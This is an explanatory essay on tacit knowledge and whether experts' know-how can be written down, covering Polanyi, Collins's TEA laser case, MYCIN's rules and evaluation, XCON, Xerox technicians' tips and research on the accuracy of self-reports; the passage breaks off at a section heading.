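# Can language models turn tacit expert knowledge into explicit text, and what is lost?

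## Tacit knowledge and what it means to put it into words

Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person uses but has not stated, and may be unable to state. An experienced baker can feel when the dough is ready but usually can't explain much of the rule behind that judgment. Explicit knowledge is knowledge in words, rules or formulas that a reader can use. Externalisation is the general term for turning tacit knowledge into explicit text by any method. Elicitation is the narrower term for drawing knowledge out of an expert through questions, tasks or observation.

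People have practical reasons to want tacit knowledge written down, since experts take their know-how with them when they retire. The need grew from the 1960s on, when artificial intelligence researchers built expert systems, programs that reason with rules from human experts, and had to find ways to get those rules from the experts. Today people ask language models to interview experts or to write down rules from records of their work. Both efforts raise an older question, debated in philosophy and sociology, about how much of a skill can be put into text.

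### Polanyi and Ryle

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy, started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", a phrase that is now widely quoted. His example was that we can pick out a face we know from a million others, but usually cannot say how we do it.

Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, points out that the slogan leaves the strength of "can" open. It could mean that a person cannot tell everything at once but could tell it piece by piece, or that some of it can never be put into words. The difference matters to anyone planning to interview an expert, because extra hours of interviewing help only in the first case.

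Polanyi also worked out how cyclists stay upright, which they do without knowing how. A rider who tips to one side steers into a curve on that side, and the radius r of the curve should follow r ∼ v²/α, where v is the speed and α the angle of imbalance. Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the radius needed for the same tilt, while doubling the tilt at the same speed halves it. Although the formula makes the rule explicit, learning it doesn't give someone the skill, because a rider has no time to calculate the radius before falling.

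Two decades earlier, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had distinguished knowing that from knowing how. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France means accepting something true. People show that they know how to play chess or tie a reef knot by doing it, and they can know how without being able to recite anything. In a 1945 lecture and then in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle argued against the view that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then carrying it out. He argued that people can consult a rule well or stupidly, because they have to pick the right one and see that it fits the case. If every intelligent act required a prior consultation, that consultation would require another, and the regress would keep anyone from ever starting. So some ability must not depend on having consulted a rule.

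Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disagreed with Ryle in 2001, arguing that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing, of a certain way of riding, that it is a way to ride. But they added that the rider must grasp this practically. A reader may well know the sentence without having that practical grasp, so the dispute changes little for someone who wants a usable text. Ryle's argument still limits every rulebook, because its reader must already know how to apply rules.

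A teacher can, for example, state the rules for solving an algebra equation in one lesson: get all the x's on one side, and change a term's sign when it changes sides. But in *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) observed that the pupil also has to know that x means the same in chalk as in ballpoint and on any day of the week, that a capital X may mean something else, and that x in one equation need not equal x in the next. When Collins tried to list these unspoken rules, the list grew towards a catalogue of every past use of x, which would be no guide to the next use.

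### Collins's three kinds

Collins worked on tacit knowledge for some forty years and came to think that people, including his younger self, had grouped together things that stay unsaid for different reasons. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he sorts them into three kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge stays tacit only because someone is keeping a secret or because the expert doesn't realize the learner needs to be told. Collins calls the second case "mismatched saliences" because the two people attend to different things, so the expert doesn't volunteer the point and the learner doesn't know to ask. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by living or working in one. Cycling in traffic requires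 this collective knowledge. The rider has to catch a driver's eye at a junction in a way that secures safe passage and provokes nothing else, and how to do that differs between Amsterdam and Delhi, as Collins wrote in a passage reprinted in Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*.

Collins thinks relational and somatic knowledge can become explicit in principle. No rider can use the formula for balancing a bicycle, but a robot with faster reactions might. He thinks collective knowledge cannot become explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning that no series of small steps from present science leads there. He offers no proof, and says that some genius may explain the social tomorrow.

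Thornton objects that a robot's ability to use a formula does not make a human rider's knowledge any less tacit. On his reading, Collins has shifted from what riders know to what the task is like. The objection seems right, and it is useful because it separates two questions that people easily confuse: whether anyone can write a correct description of a task, and whether a particular reader can do the task using that description.

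Most real skills mix the three kinds of tacit knowledge. In Collins's analysis of a master baker, a machine could do much of the work, but judging how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable takes collective tacit knowledge. Experts cannot tell by introspection which kind they are using, because all three feel the same to them.

A little evidence on the mixture comes from medicine. In *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, the physician Stephen Henry describes a study in which he and his colleagues filmed routine office visits, then used the film to interview the doctors and patients about what they had been thinking and doing. Most of the comments concerned relational knowledge, things the person had failed to notice during the visit. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to draw out tacit knowledge through interviews, but the method biases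 the result because it leaves out whatever people can't put into words.

### The laser that would not lase

Collins's best-known example of relational knowledge is the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) carbon dioxide laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. At ordinary air pressure, an electric discharge in a gas tends to collapse into an arc. The Canadians avoided this by sending the current across the tube in pulses too short for an arc to build up. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to build one, and interviewed their members in some depth. He later visited five more laboratories in North America. The laser was convenient to study because anyone could tell when it worked: it made the laboratory wall smoke when pointed at it.

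Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had hired someone from such a laboratory.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described one piece of knowledge that the paper builders lacked. A circuit diagram shows a line joining a capacitor to the laser's top electrode, but the line's length doesn't show how long the wire should be. The capacitor is big and heavy, so people who had only the diagram stood it on the bench and ran a lead up to the electrode. People who had been to a working laboratory built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor up close to the electrode. The difference mattered because a longer lead has more inductance, the property by which a conductor opposes changes in current, and a laser that depends on very fast pulses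 cannot tolerate much of it.

The early successful builders may not have known this either. They copied existing designs, including the short lead, and the explanation came later. Once someone had the explanation, one sentence was enough to tell others to keep the top lead short.

Thornton doubts that the early copyists had any knowledge of the lead, tacit or otherwise, since nobody was paying attention to its length. Collins (2001) had already allowed for such cases in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*. He separates mismatched salience, where the expert could answer if the learner asked, from "unrecognized knowledge", where the expert does the right thing without realising that it matters and a visitor picks up the habit. Whether to call that knowledge is perhaps a matter of taste. Either way, no interview in 1970 could have revealed why the lead was short, although someone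 could have measured it.

Laboratories also stressed the wrong details in their instructions. One passed on the equations for the curved shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. Another laboratory found the machining impossible. Yet a British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimates that the misunderstanding wasted perhaps six months and £2,000. Some information was also withheld deliberately. One scientist told Collins that he gave visitors the truth, "but not the whole truth".

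The case is good but imperfect evidence that written instructions are not enough. It covers only a dozen laboratories. Contact did not guarantee success, and one British group gave up after building what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser and failing to get it to run. Even the inventors had no settled theory of the device, so some of what the articles left out was not known to anyone. Collins acknowledged that someone might still build a TEA laser from published articles alone.

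### Explicit for whom?

A later article about the laser gave far more detail, including scale drawings, machining instructions and manufacturers' part numbers. One American university laboratory that set out to build the laser from it first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were correct. Physicists with a laser workshop could at least see which number to doubt, but someone without that background would not have known to call.

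Henry gives a medical version, using a written procedure for diagnosing a rash. The procedure depends on the patient thinking the rash is worth a visit, and the threshold for that varies between cultures. It also depends on a doctor who can tell a rash from a bruise or a burn, and so choose the right procedure, and who knows from training what its terms mean. A dermatologist may find nothing missing, but a novice can get stuck before the first step, unable to decide whether the patient has a rash. A conventional computer program gets stuck even earlier, because it acts only on conditions that a programmer has spelled out.

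So calling a text explicit makes little sense without saying who will use it. The same page can be complete for a colleague, incomplete for a student and useless to a machine. The bicycle formula, by contrast, may be enough for a robot even though it is useless to a rider.

### Three routes to a text

There are three ways to put expert know-how into writing: asking the expert, inferring rules from what the expert does (by watching or going through records), and using what people have already written.

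Asking experts is the only one of these methods that directly reveals their own reasons and aims, but it fails when they do not know what they are doing right. Watching would have revealed the short lead, but an observer who does not understand the device cannot tell which features matter and will copy the colour of the frame as well as its height. Partly for this reason, cognitive task analysis, a family of structured methods for recovering the decisions behind skilled work, combines asking with watching.

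Existing text is plentiful and easy to obtain, but people wrote it for their own purposes. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that its authors have done something, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Georgescu and Narayanamurti add in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* that articles almost never record failures and dead ends. Researchers pass these on over lunch or at poster sessions, and some of the knowledge is lost when a technician retires. Georgescu and Narayanamurti think some of it is information that nobody bothered to write down.

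Builders of expert systems questioned experts and coded their answers, whereas language models learn from existing text, as Collins (2024) describes in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*. He warns against the common mistake of treating the internet as the sum of human knowledge. He returned to language models in a 2026 paper with Thorne.

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Developers then train the model further on human ratings of its answers and on tasks whose results a computer can check. The prompt, the text a user supplies with a request, does not change the weights. The model computes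 each new word from the prompt and the words it has produced so far. Instructions in the prompt can therefore change the output immediately, but only while they remain there. These instructions can come from any of the three routes: an interview with an expert, rules inferred from the expert's records, or an old manual.

### Two measures of loss

To measure how much tacit knowledge is lost when it is put into words, researchers need a standard of comparison, and they can use either of two.

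One way to measure the loss is to count missing steps. Several experts each describe the same task, and a researcher merges their accounts into a gold-standard list. The score is the share of that list which a single expert's account leaves out. If the merged list has 40 steps and one surgeon names 28, the loss is 12 out of 40, or 30 per cent.

The other is a shortfall in performance. Someone attempts the task with only the text for help, and the researcher compares the result with that of the expert or of someone who learned by working alongside the expert. If the expert succeeds in 90 cases out of 100 and the reader in 60, the shortfall is 30 cases, whatever the text includes or omits.

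A step count is easier to get, but it misses anything that all the experts leave out. If none of the first TEA laser builders knew that the short lead mattered, a list merged from their accounts would not have included it. A step count also treats all steps alike, although some omissions may be harmless and others may stop the laser from working. Measuring readers' performance avoids both problems, but a poor result may be the reader's fault. Results from novices also reveal little about how well an expert's colleagues would do.

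In the sapphire study that Collins published in 2001, success was a matter of degree, unlike with the laser, which either worked or did not. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported quality factors of up to 400 million for sapphire crystals at room temperature. The quality factor measures how slowly a struck object stops ringing. Laboratories elsewhere tried to repeat the measurement but got no higher than about 50 million. In 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow and a Moscow physicist spent a week in Glasgow, but they still did not get a high reading. The group passed 100 million in June 1999, after another week of joint work in Glasgow.

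That eightfold gap can't all be attributed to missing words, because crystals differ in quality. The Moscow physicist had left a crystal behind after his first visit, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending it, with poor results. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal had never been as good as he had told them.

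## Expert systems from the 1960s to the 1990s: turning interviews into rules

Two of the earliest expert systems came from Stanford University. DENDRAL, from the 1960s, inferred the structure of an unknown chemical compound from instrument readings. MYCIN, from 1972, advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis, often before the laboratory had identified the organism causing the infection.

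The DENDRAL team soon learned to keep knowledge separate from the code that used it. An early version stored the atomic weight of carbon inside a function, so a programmer had to edit the function to add a new element or isotope. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in the Stanford group's book about MYCIN, this was where the group first encountered the problem of knowledge acquisition. Moving the facts into tables made them easy to add, but somebody still had to collect them, and for MYCIN most had to come from doctors. A knowledge engineer did this by questioning the expert and turning the answers into rules.

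### From interview to rule

The engineer began by talking with the expert until they agreed on the concepts the program would need and how they were related. This was the hardest stage because the engineer knew far less about the subject than the expert, and the words an expert uses with a beginner are probably too crude for solving difficult problems.

After that, the work followed a repeating cycle. The expert told the engineer which rules to add or change. The engineer made the changes and reran old cases to see whether anything had broken. If it had, they discussed the problem and tried again. Otherwise, the expert ran the program on new cases until it made a mistake, which started the next round. They stopped once the program had handled a good number of cases without trouble.

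Typing in a rule was quicker than the rest of the work. In a 1974 example, the engineer entered four conditions in rough English (the organism is a gram-negative rod, is anaerobic, came from the blood, and probably entered through the gut) and the conclusion that it was probably a bacteroides. The program prompted for a certainty from 1 to 10, and the engineer typed 9. The program then split "gram negative rod" into two conditions, one for how the organism takes up a stain and one for its shape, and printed the rule back for approval.

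The loop improved on a plain interview because the expert did not have to think of everything in advance. A wrong answer on a real case could remind a doctor of something that had seemed too obvious to mention. This partly solves the problem that Collins calls mismatched saliences, but only for the cases that someone runs.

The Stanford team had hoped that experts could write each rule without looking at the others or learning how the program would use it, but experts could not always do either. Some wanted to see similar rules before adding one, mostly because they found it hard to assign a number to a rule on its own. Sometimes they also needed to know how a new rule would affect the final answer. The team built a program called TEIRESIAS so that experts could find and correct faulty rules themselves, but the infectious disease specialists never routinely used all of it. The rule base still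 grew from 200 rules in 1975 to almost 500 by 1978, according to Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*.

### One rule and its number

*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reprints a rule about steroids that shows what the doctors' knowledge looked like once it had been written as rules. The chapter is an edited version of the 1983 article "The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System" by William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project as a student in 1975. The rule, number 543, has four conditions: the infection is meningitis, the only evidence about the organism is circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids. If all four hold, there is evidence for several organisms, including *E. coli* with a certainty factor of 0.4.

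A certainty factor is a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). MYCIN calculated a rule's support for its conclusion by multiplying the certainty of the rule's least certain condition by the rule's own certainty factor. If all four conditions are certain, the steroids rule gives *E. coli* a support of 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. If the doctor is only 0.5 certain that the meningitis is bacterial, the support falls to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

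Suppose the same patient is also an alcoholic. Another rule, number 535, gives *E. coli* 0.2 when an adult with bacterial meningitis is an alcoholic. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, also from the Stanford book, gives the formula for combining two positive factors x and y:

x + y(1 − x)

If every condition is certain, the two rules together give 0.4 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.52. The steroids rule contributes 0.4, and the alcoholism rule adds a fifth of the remaining distance to 1. Applying the rules in the other order gives the same result, 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52, and the total cannot exceed 1 however much uncertain evidence is added.

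MYCIN originally combined the evidence for a conclusion into one figure and the evidence against it into another, then subtracted the second from the first. This could give a single contrary rule too much weight. Eight or nine favourable rules might bring the support to 0.999, but one contrary rule at 0.8 would cut the result to 0.199, and MYCIN ignored any result at or below 0.2. From about 1977 the team divided the difference by one minus the smaller of the two figures, which raised the result in this example to 0.199 / 0.2, or 0.995.

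It is less clear what the doctors meant by the numbers. Some came from published statistics, but most combined the likelihood of a disease with the harm of missing it. In burn patients, for example, MYCIN gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, which often kills and resists most common antibiotics, and left out several other organisms that can infect burns. A reader who took the number for a probability would misunderstand the rule. Members of the project argued about this by email in 1976. Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without hurting the system's performance, and doubted that medicine was exact enough to distinguish 0.175 from 0.225.

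An experiment in 1979 suggests that the exact numbers hardly mattered. Clancey and a colleague, Greg Cooper, rounded every factor to progressively coarser scales and reran ten meningitis cases. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, MYCIN's list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but its recommended treatment changed in only three. One drug often covers many organisms, so a rough ranking was usually enough. Most of the useful knowledge must have been in the links doctors made between findings and organisms, which they could also state more easily than the numbers.

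### MYCIN against the physicians

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in the field, a resident and a medical student all received a written summary of each case. The eight people could use any reference book and take as long as they liked. The treatment the hospital had given served as a tenth set of prescriptions.

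Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a program. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable, and the first two ratings counted as acceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
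|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (average 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's score of 65 per cent was higher than the best specialist's 62.5. The evaluators often disagreed with each other. In one case, four of them would have prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, but the other four rejected this because they wanted a second drug as well. Neither MYCIN nor the hospital's doctors missed a treatable organism, but the doctors tended to manage this by prescribing several broad antibiotics at once, while MYCIN was more selective.

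The evaluation shows that rules from interviews, with some help from published cases and hospital records, could produce advice that outside experts found about as good as a specialist's. MYCIN led the best specialist by two ratings on ten cases, which is too little to show that it was better than that person. The blinding was important because Victor Yu had developed the meningitis rules himself.

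The design made the task easier because everyone worked from a written summary. A doctor had already examined the patient and decided what was worth writing down. The study therefore compared only the steps after observation, and did not test the skill in Henry's example, where a doctor must tell a rash from a bruise.

### R1 and the bottleneck

Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, put an expert system into daily commercial use. Customers ordered its VAX computers as a list of parts, and somebody had to check that the order was complete and work out how the roughly 90 components fitted together. Three earlier attempts to automate this with ordinary programming had failed. In 1978 the company and a group under John McDermott at Carnegie Mellon University began building a rule-based system called R1, later renamed XCON.

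In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) traced the development of a company's system for configuring VAX orders. The 1980 prototype had about 750 rules, and people at the company nearly cancelled the project three times because the system kept making mistakes. By 1986 it had about 3,500 rules and configured over 97 percent of VAX orders, faster and more accurately than before. This took more than 50 person-years, or about 55 new rules per person per year, roughly one a week, although some of the effort presumably went into other work.

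About 35 per cent of the new rules covered new types of computer, 15 per cent covered new duties such as laying out cables, and somewhat under 40 per cent made major refinements to the system's knowledge. By that count, the refinements alone added more rules than the whole prototype had contained. Much of this knowledge came out only when someone reported a bad configuration and a particular employee had the job of finding the missing or incorrect rule, so the company's configuration experts had not been withholding all of it in 1980. Maintenance was still expensive in 1986, though Bobrow and colleagues judged it well worth the cost.

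Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped start DENDRAL, gave this difficulty its name. He argued in the late 1970s that an expert system's power comes much more from its knowledge than from its method of reasoning, and he called acquiring that knowledge the critical bottleneck in artificial intelligence. He compared the existing practice to a cottage industry, in which individual computer scientists sat with individual experts and painstakingly drew out their rules of thumb.

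The evidence for the bottleneck comes mostly from people who built the systems, who agree that turning interviews into rules was slow. They did not measure what share of an expert's knowledge the interviews missed, though researchers later did so with surgeons. Shadbolt (1989) writes in *Expert systems*, a history of the field, that experts in some fields have no real notion of the strategy they are following, which is a reason to expect gaps. He also notes that four of the six early systems he names never got past the prototype stage, although missing knowledge may not have been the cause in each case.

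The bottleneck was much less severe for some jobs than for others. Shadbolt quotes Alan Bundy, a British researcher, who was surprised in 1987 by how many commercially interesting problems could be solved with fewer than 100 rules on a personal computer, typically for finding faults in one piece of specialised equipment. Some researchers also tried to avoid interviews. In a well-known soybean disease project, the rules a program learned from examples outperformed those an expert had stated.

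### What the rules left out

By the end of the 1970s, MYCIN had about 450 rules from experienced doctors, and the evaluation had shown that they worked. The rules seemed suitable for teaching, so Clancey built a program called GUIDON to teach them to medical students. His *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* describes a session in which the student acted as a consultant. GUIDON gave the age, sex and laboratory reports of a sick patient, and the student asked for more information and proposed diagnoses. The program then compared the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's on the same case.

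Clancey found that MYCIN's rules were "not sufficient in themselves" for teaching. One short rule puzzled him from the start: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that he wrote an essay in 1975 about why it was so difficult to understand. The rule exists because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN contained none of this explanation, so a student who asked the program why could get back only the rule or the goal it served.

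Clancey calls this kind of missing knowledge "support", meaning whatever justifies a rule. For the steroids rule, the support is that steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. Wallis and Shortliffe give another example, a rule that recommends two antibiotics together without stating that each strengthens the other.

The rules also lacked a strategy for what to consider and when. In one consultation, MYCIN asked in turn about surgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection caught in hospital, ear infection and burns. There was no medical reasoning behind the order in which it tried the rules for a given question. It went by rule number, and the rules were numbered in the order people had entered them. Doctors have reasons for their order. They might consider common causes before rare ones, or ask whether anything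 has weakened the patient's defences before asking about particular drugs.

To follow advice like that, a student needs to know which causes are common and which conditions count as weakened defences. Clancey calls the categories that organise such facts "structure", and MYCIN had very little of it. Its knowledge base contained no statement that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Other knowledge was present but disguised. The alcoholism rule applies only to patients over 17 because the rule writer assumed that children are not alcoholics and wanted to avoid a pointless question, but the age limit looks like a medical finding.

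MYCIN could work without the missing steps because they come out the same way in nearly every case. Tetracycline damages growing teeth in every child, so a program gains nothing by working through the chemistry. The missing steps matter when a patient is unusual. A doctor who knows that the rule is meant to protect teeth can break it when the infection might kill the child. Clancey also mentions a meningitis caused by a fungus from California's San Joaquin Valley, which doctors would normally suspect only in people who had been there. When freak winds carried the fungus to the San Francisco Bay Area, patients caught the disease at home. MYCIN's rules could not cover these cases, but a doctor who understood how the disease spreads could make sense of them.

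Asking the doctors for their reasons would have solved only part of the problem. Clancey rebuilt the rule base as a new system, NEOMYCIN, with the strategy and the categories written out separately, and he needed many hours with the original rule authors to untangle what they had meant. A lot of the knowledge was therefore relational in Collins's sense, and further questions recovered it. But physicians very often could not explain why a rule they followed was correct, or explained it so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally took. Some had perhaps forgotten the reason, and others may never have learned it.

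An explanation also has no natural stopping point. Explaining the tetracycline rule leads to bone chemistry, and then to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thinks an explanation satisfies people once it reaches something they already understand, such as that people don't want black teeth. How much to write therefore depends on the reader. An explanation can also be useful without being true. Medical students kept learning that bacteria "eat" glucose long after research had discredited the idea, and it helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis.

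Clancey's evidence comes from analysing the rules, not from a trial comparing students who got the reasons behind them with students who didn't. In the 1970s he thought the reasons showed why a rule was correct, but by 1993 he described them as explanations made up afterwards, useful for working out why somebody wrote the rule and for improving it. This change of mind does not affect the basic finding. The same written rules matched a specialist's judgement when a program applied them to ordinary cases, but did not let a student see why the advice was right or how to arrive at it.

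### Do experts follow rules at all?

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, and his brother Stuart, an engineer there, thought the knowledge engineers were looking for something that did not exist. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they described five stages of skill, from novice to expert. Novices follow rules they can apply without understanding the situation; a learner driver, for example, changes gear at a set speed. With experience people begin to recognise whole situations, and experts mostly see what to do because the situation resembles some of the thousands they have met before. Asking experts for their rules makes them go back to the beginner's stage and recite rules they once learned but no longer use. A program built from those rules might be competent, but the brothers expected it to fall short of the expert.

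The brothers had some evidence from Air Force instructors, who taught student pilots a fixed order for scanning the instruments and believed that they followed it themselves. Psychologists recorded the instructors' eye movements and found that they did not. The brothers also had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, even though the sums should have left him little attention for reasoning through his moves.

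The instructor pilots are good evidence that people can be wrong about their own rules, but a rule the instructors had never noticed might still predict where they looked. Polanyi's formula similarly describes what a cyclist does without the cyclist knowing it. Kaplan's games show that he did not need to reason consciously, but they don't show what was going on in his head.

Knowledge engineers usually replied that experts had "compiled" their knowledge, as a computer turns a readable program into fast machine code, and that careful questioning could recover the original. Clancey's work weakens this reply, because he found that most of MYCIN's rules were not condensed versions of longer reasoning the doctors had once gone through. He still thought the basic links between a finding and a disease were psychologically real.

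A better reply is that the program does not have to think like an expert. Patrick Suppes, a Stanford philosopher, had pressed the MYCIN team to say whether they were modelling how doctors think or how they ought to think. They said they were doing neither, and that they wanted a program that reached good decisions and that doctors could understand. Their answer also works as a reply to the Dreyfus brothers, though it wasn't meant as one. If the aim is good prescriptions, the blinded evaluation is a better test than any theory of how doctors think, and MYCIN did better on it than one would expect from the brothers' view.

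The reply, however, gives up the claim that the rules are the expert's know-how in written form. It treats them as something new that the engineer and the doctor made together, and their quality depends on testing. The objection also still largely holds where nobody can first summarize the situation in writing, because producing that summary may be most of the skill.

### Stories and tips at Xerox

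Xerox tried to record know-how in an expert system called Pride, which helped already knowledgeable engineers design the paper path inside a photocopier. Bobrow and colleagues, who worked at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, report that interviews for Pride showed that no single engineer had all the knowledge. Some could produce a plausible design but couldn't tell whether it would work, while others mainly analysed their colleagues' designs. The builders assumed that some knowledge would always be missing, so when Pride ran out of acceptable changes to a design, it prompted the engineer for guidance.

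Julian Orr, an anthropologist at the same centre, studied the technicians who repaired the copiers at customers' offices, and published his account as *Talking about Machines* (1996). Xerox gave them manuals with step-by-step diagnostic procedures, in which the result of each test determined whether to run another or replace a part. The procedures worked for faults that their writers had foreseen. Like MYCIN's rules, they gave the next step with little explanation of the reason for it, so they didn't help much when a machine did something unexpected.

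In those cases technicians told stories. Two of them standing at a broken copier would go over what the customer had said, what earlier repairers had replaced and what similar machines had done, until they had an account that explained all the symptoms. In one story that Orr recorded, a change to a circuit board had altered how the machine reacted to an electrical fault in another part. The machine now shut down and, when it came back on, showed an error code that pointed to the wrong place, so no one could have found the fault by following the code. Technicians who had heard the story knew not to trust that code, and they passed such stories on over meals and coffee.

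Eureka, which began among Xerox technicians in France in the mid-1990s, put this kind of knowledge into a shared database. Researchers from Palo Alto, including Bobrow, had earlier shown technicians an artificial intelligence program that diagnosed faults from a model of the machine. The technicians were impressed but did not think it would help them much, because the faults that gave them trouble were ones nobody had designed for. They wanted each other's discoveries. A technician who had solved a new problem wrote a short tip giving the symptom, cause and remedy. Experienced colleagues checked each tip, and those they accepted went out to everyone with the author's name.

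A tip could be short because its readers were already technicians. They knew how to open the machine, what the parts were called and what normal operation sounded like, so the author had to supply only what they lacked. Similarly, the sentence about keeping the laser's top lead short was enough for somebody who could already build the rest. The authors also wrote about problems that had just surprised them, whereas an expert in an interview has to guess what the listener doesn't know. A reader standing at a broken copier could find out within minutes whether the advice worked.

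Eureka therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that people who share a trade can write down a useful part of what they know, if they choose what to write and their colleagues check it. The technicians went on telling stories, and Eureka gives no reason to think that a newcomer could learn to repair copiers from the database.

The estimates of its value come from Xerox's own people. In France they compared technicians who had the tips with a group who did not, and reported savings of up to about 10 per cent on parts and repair time. The comparison is sensible, but it could mislead if the technicians with the tips were keener to begin with or got more attention during the trial. An estimate of around $100 million for the whole company later circulated. A total like that depends on guessing how long each repair would have taken without the tip, and whether the technician would have solved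 the problem anyway or phoned a colleague who knew the fix.

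## Measuring what experts leave out

The people who built expert systems found that experts left things out, but they did not measure how much. Measuring this requires deciding how much to trust people's reports of their own thinking, which psychologists were arguing about in the late 1970s.

### The dispute over self-report

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often have no access to the mental processes behind their choices, and that when asked to explain a choice, they offer a plausible cause instead. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have mattered, almost everyone said no.

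They also drew on an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for someone holding one to reach the other. The hardest solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questions. Maier had first shown some of them a hint he knew to be useless, twirling a weight on a cord. All of those people said that the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

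An expert in an interview could make the same mistake. A surgeon asked to explain a choice of incision might repeat the textbook reason, which would be correct only if it was the real one. Nisbett and Wilson accept that such reports are sometimes right, but they think this happens when the real cause is also a plausible one. They say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't show how often people are wrong in general. Their selection was poor, though, since most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect, and several they expected not to matter did.

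Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks and when. People can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a puzzle only has to voice those thoughts. Explaining the solution later requires retrieving them from long-term memory, and people tend to fill the gaps by inference. Most of the people in Nisbett and Wilson's review were explaining after the fact. Some were asked questions their memory could not answer, such as why they acted differently from people in another version of an experiment, because they had never made that comparison.

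In simple laboratory tasks, what people report while working closely matches what they do. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people said where they would put each card and then put it there in all but 11 of 34,408 trials. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people making decisions reported more when they spoke during the task than afterwards.

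Newer evidence suggests that Nisbett and Wilson were too pessimistic about everyday choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between rental homes, or between films, that differed on nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Observers who saw all the same choices guessed the weights less accurately, so the choosers seem to have known something about how they decided that the observers couldn't work out from the choices.

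Choosing a flat from nine written attributes is very different from operating on a patient, because the attributes are already in words and the chooser has only just read them. Ericsson and Simon say that once people have repeated steps often enough for them to become automatic, they report them "less often and less fully", because the intermediate stages no longer pass through attention. Experts have repeated their steps for years. So Ericsson and Simon's defence of verbal reports supports trusting what an expert says while working, but it also predicts that the expert will leave out many of the most practised steps.

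### How cognitive task analysis works

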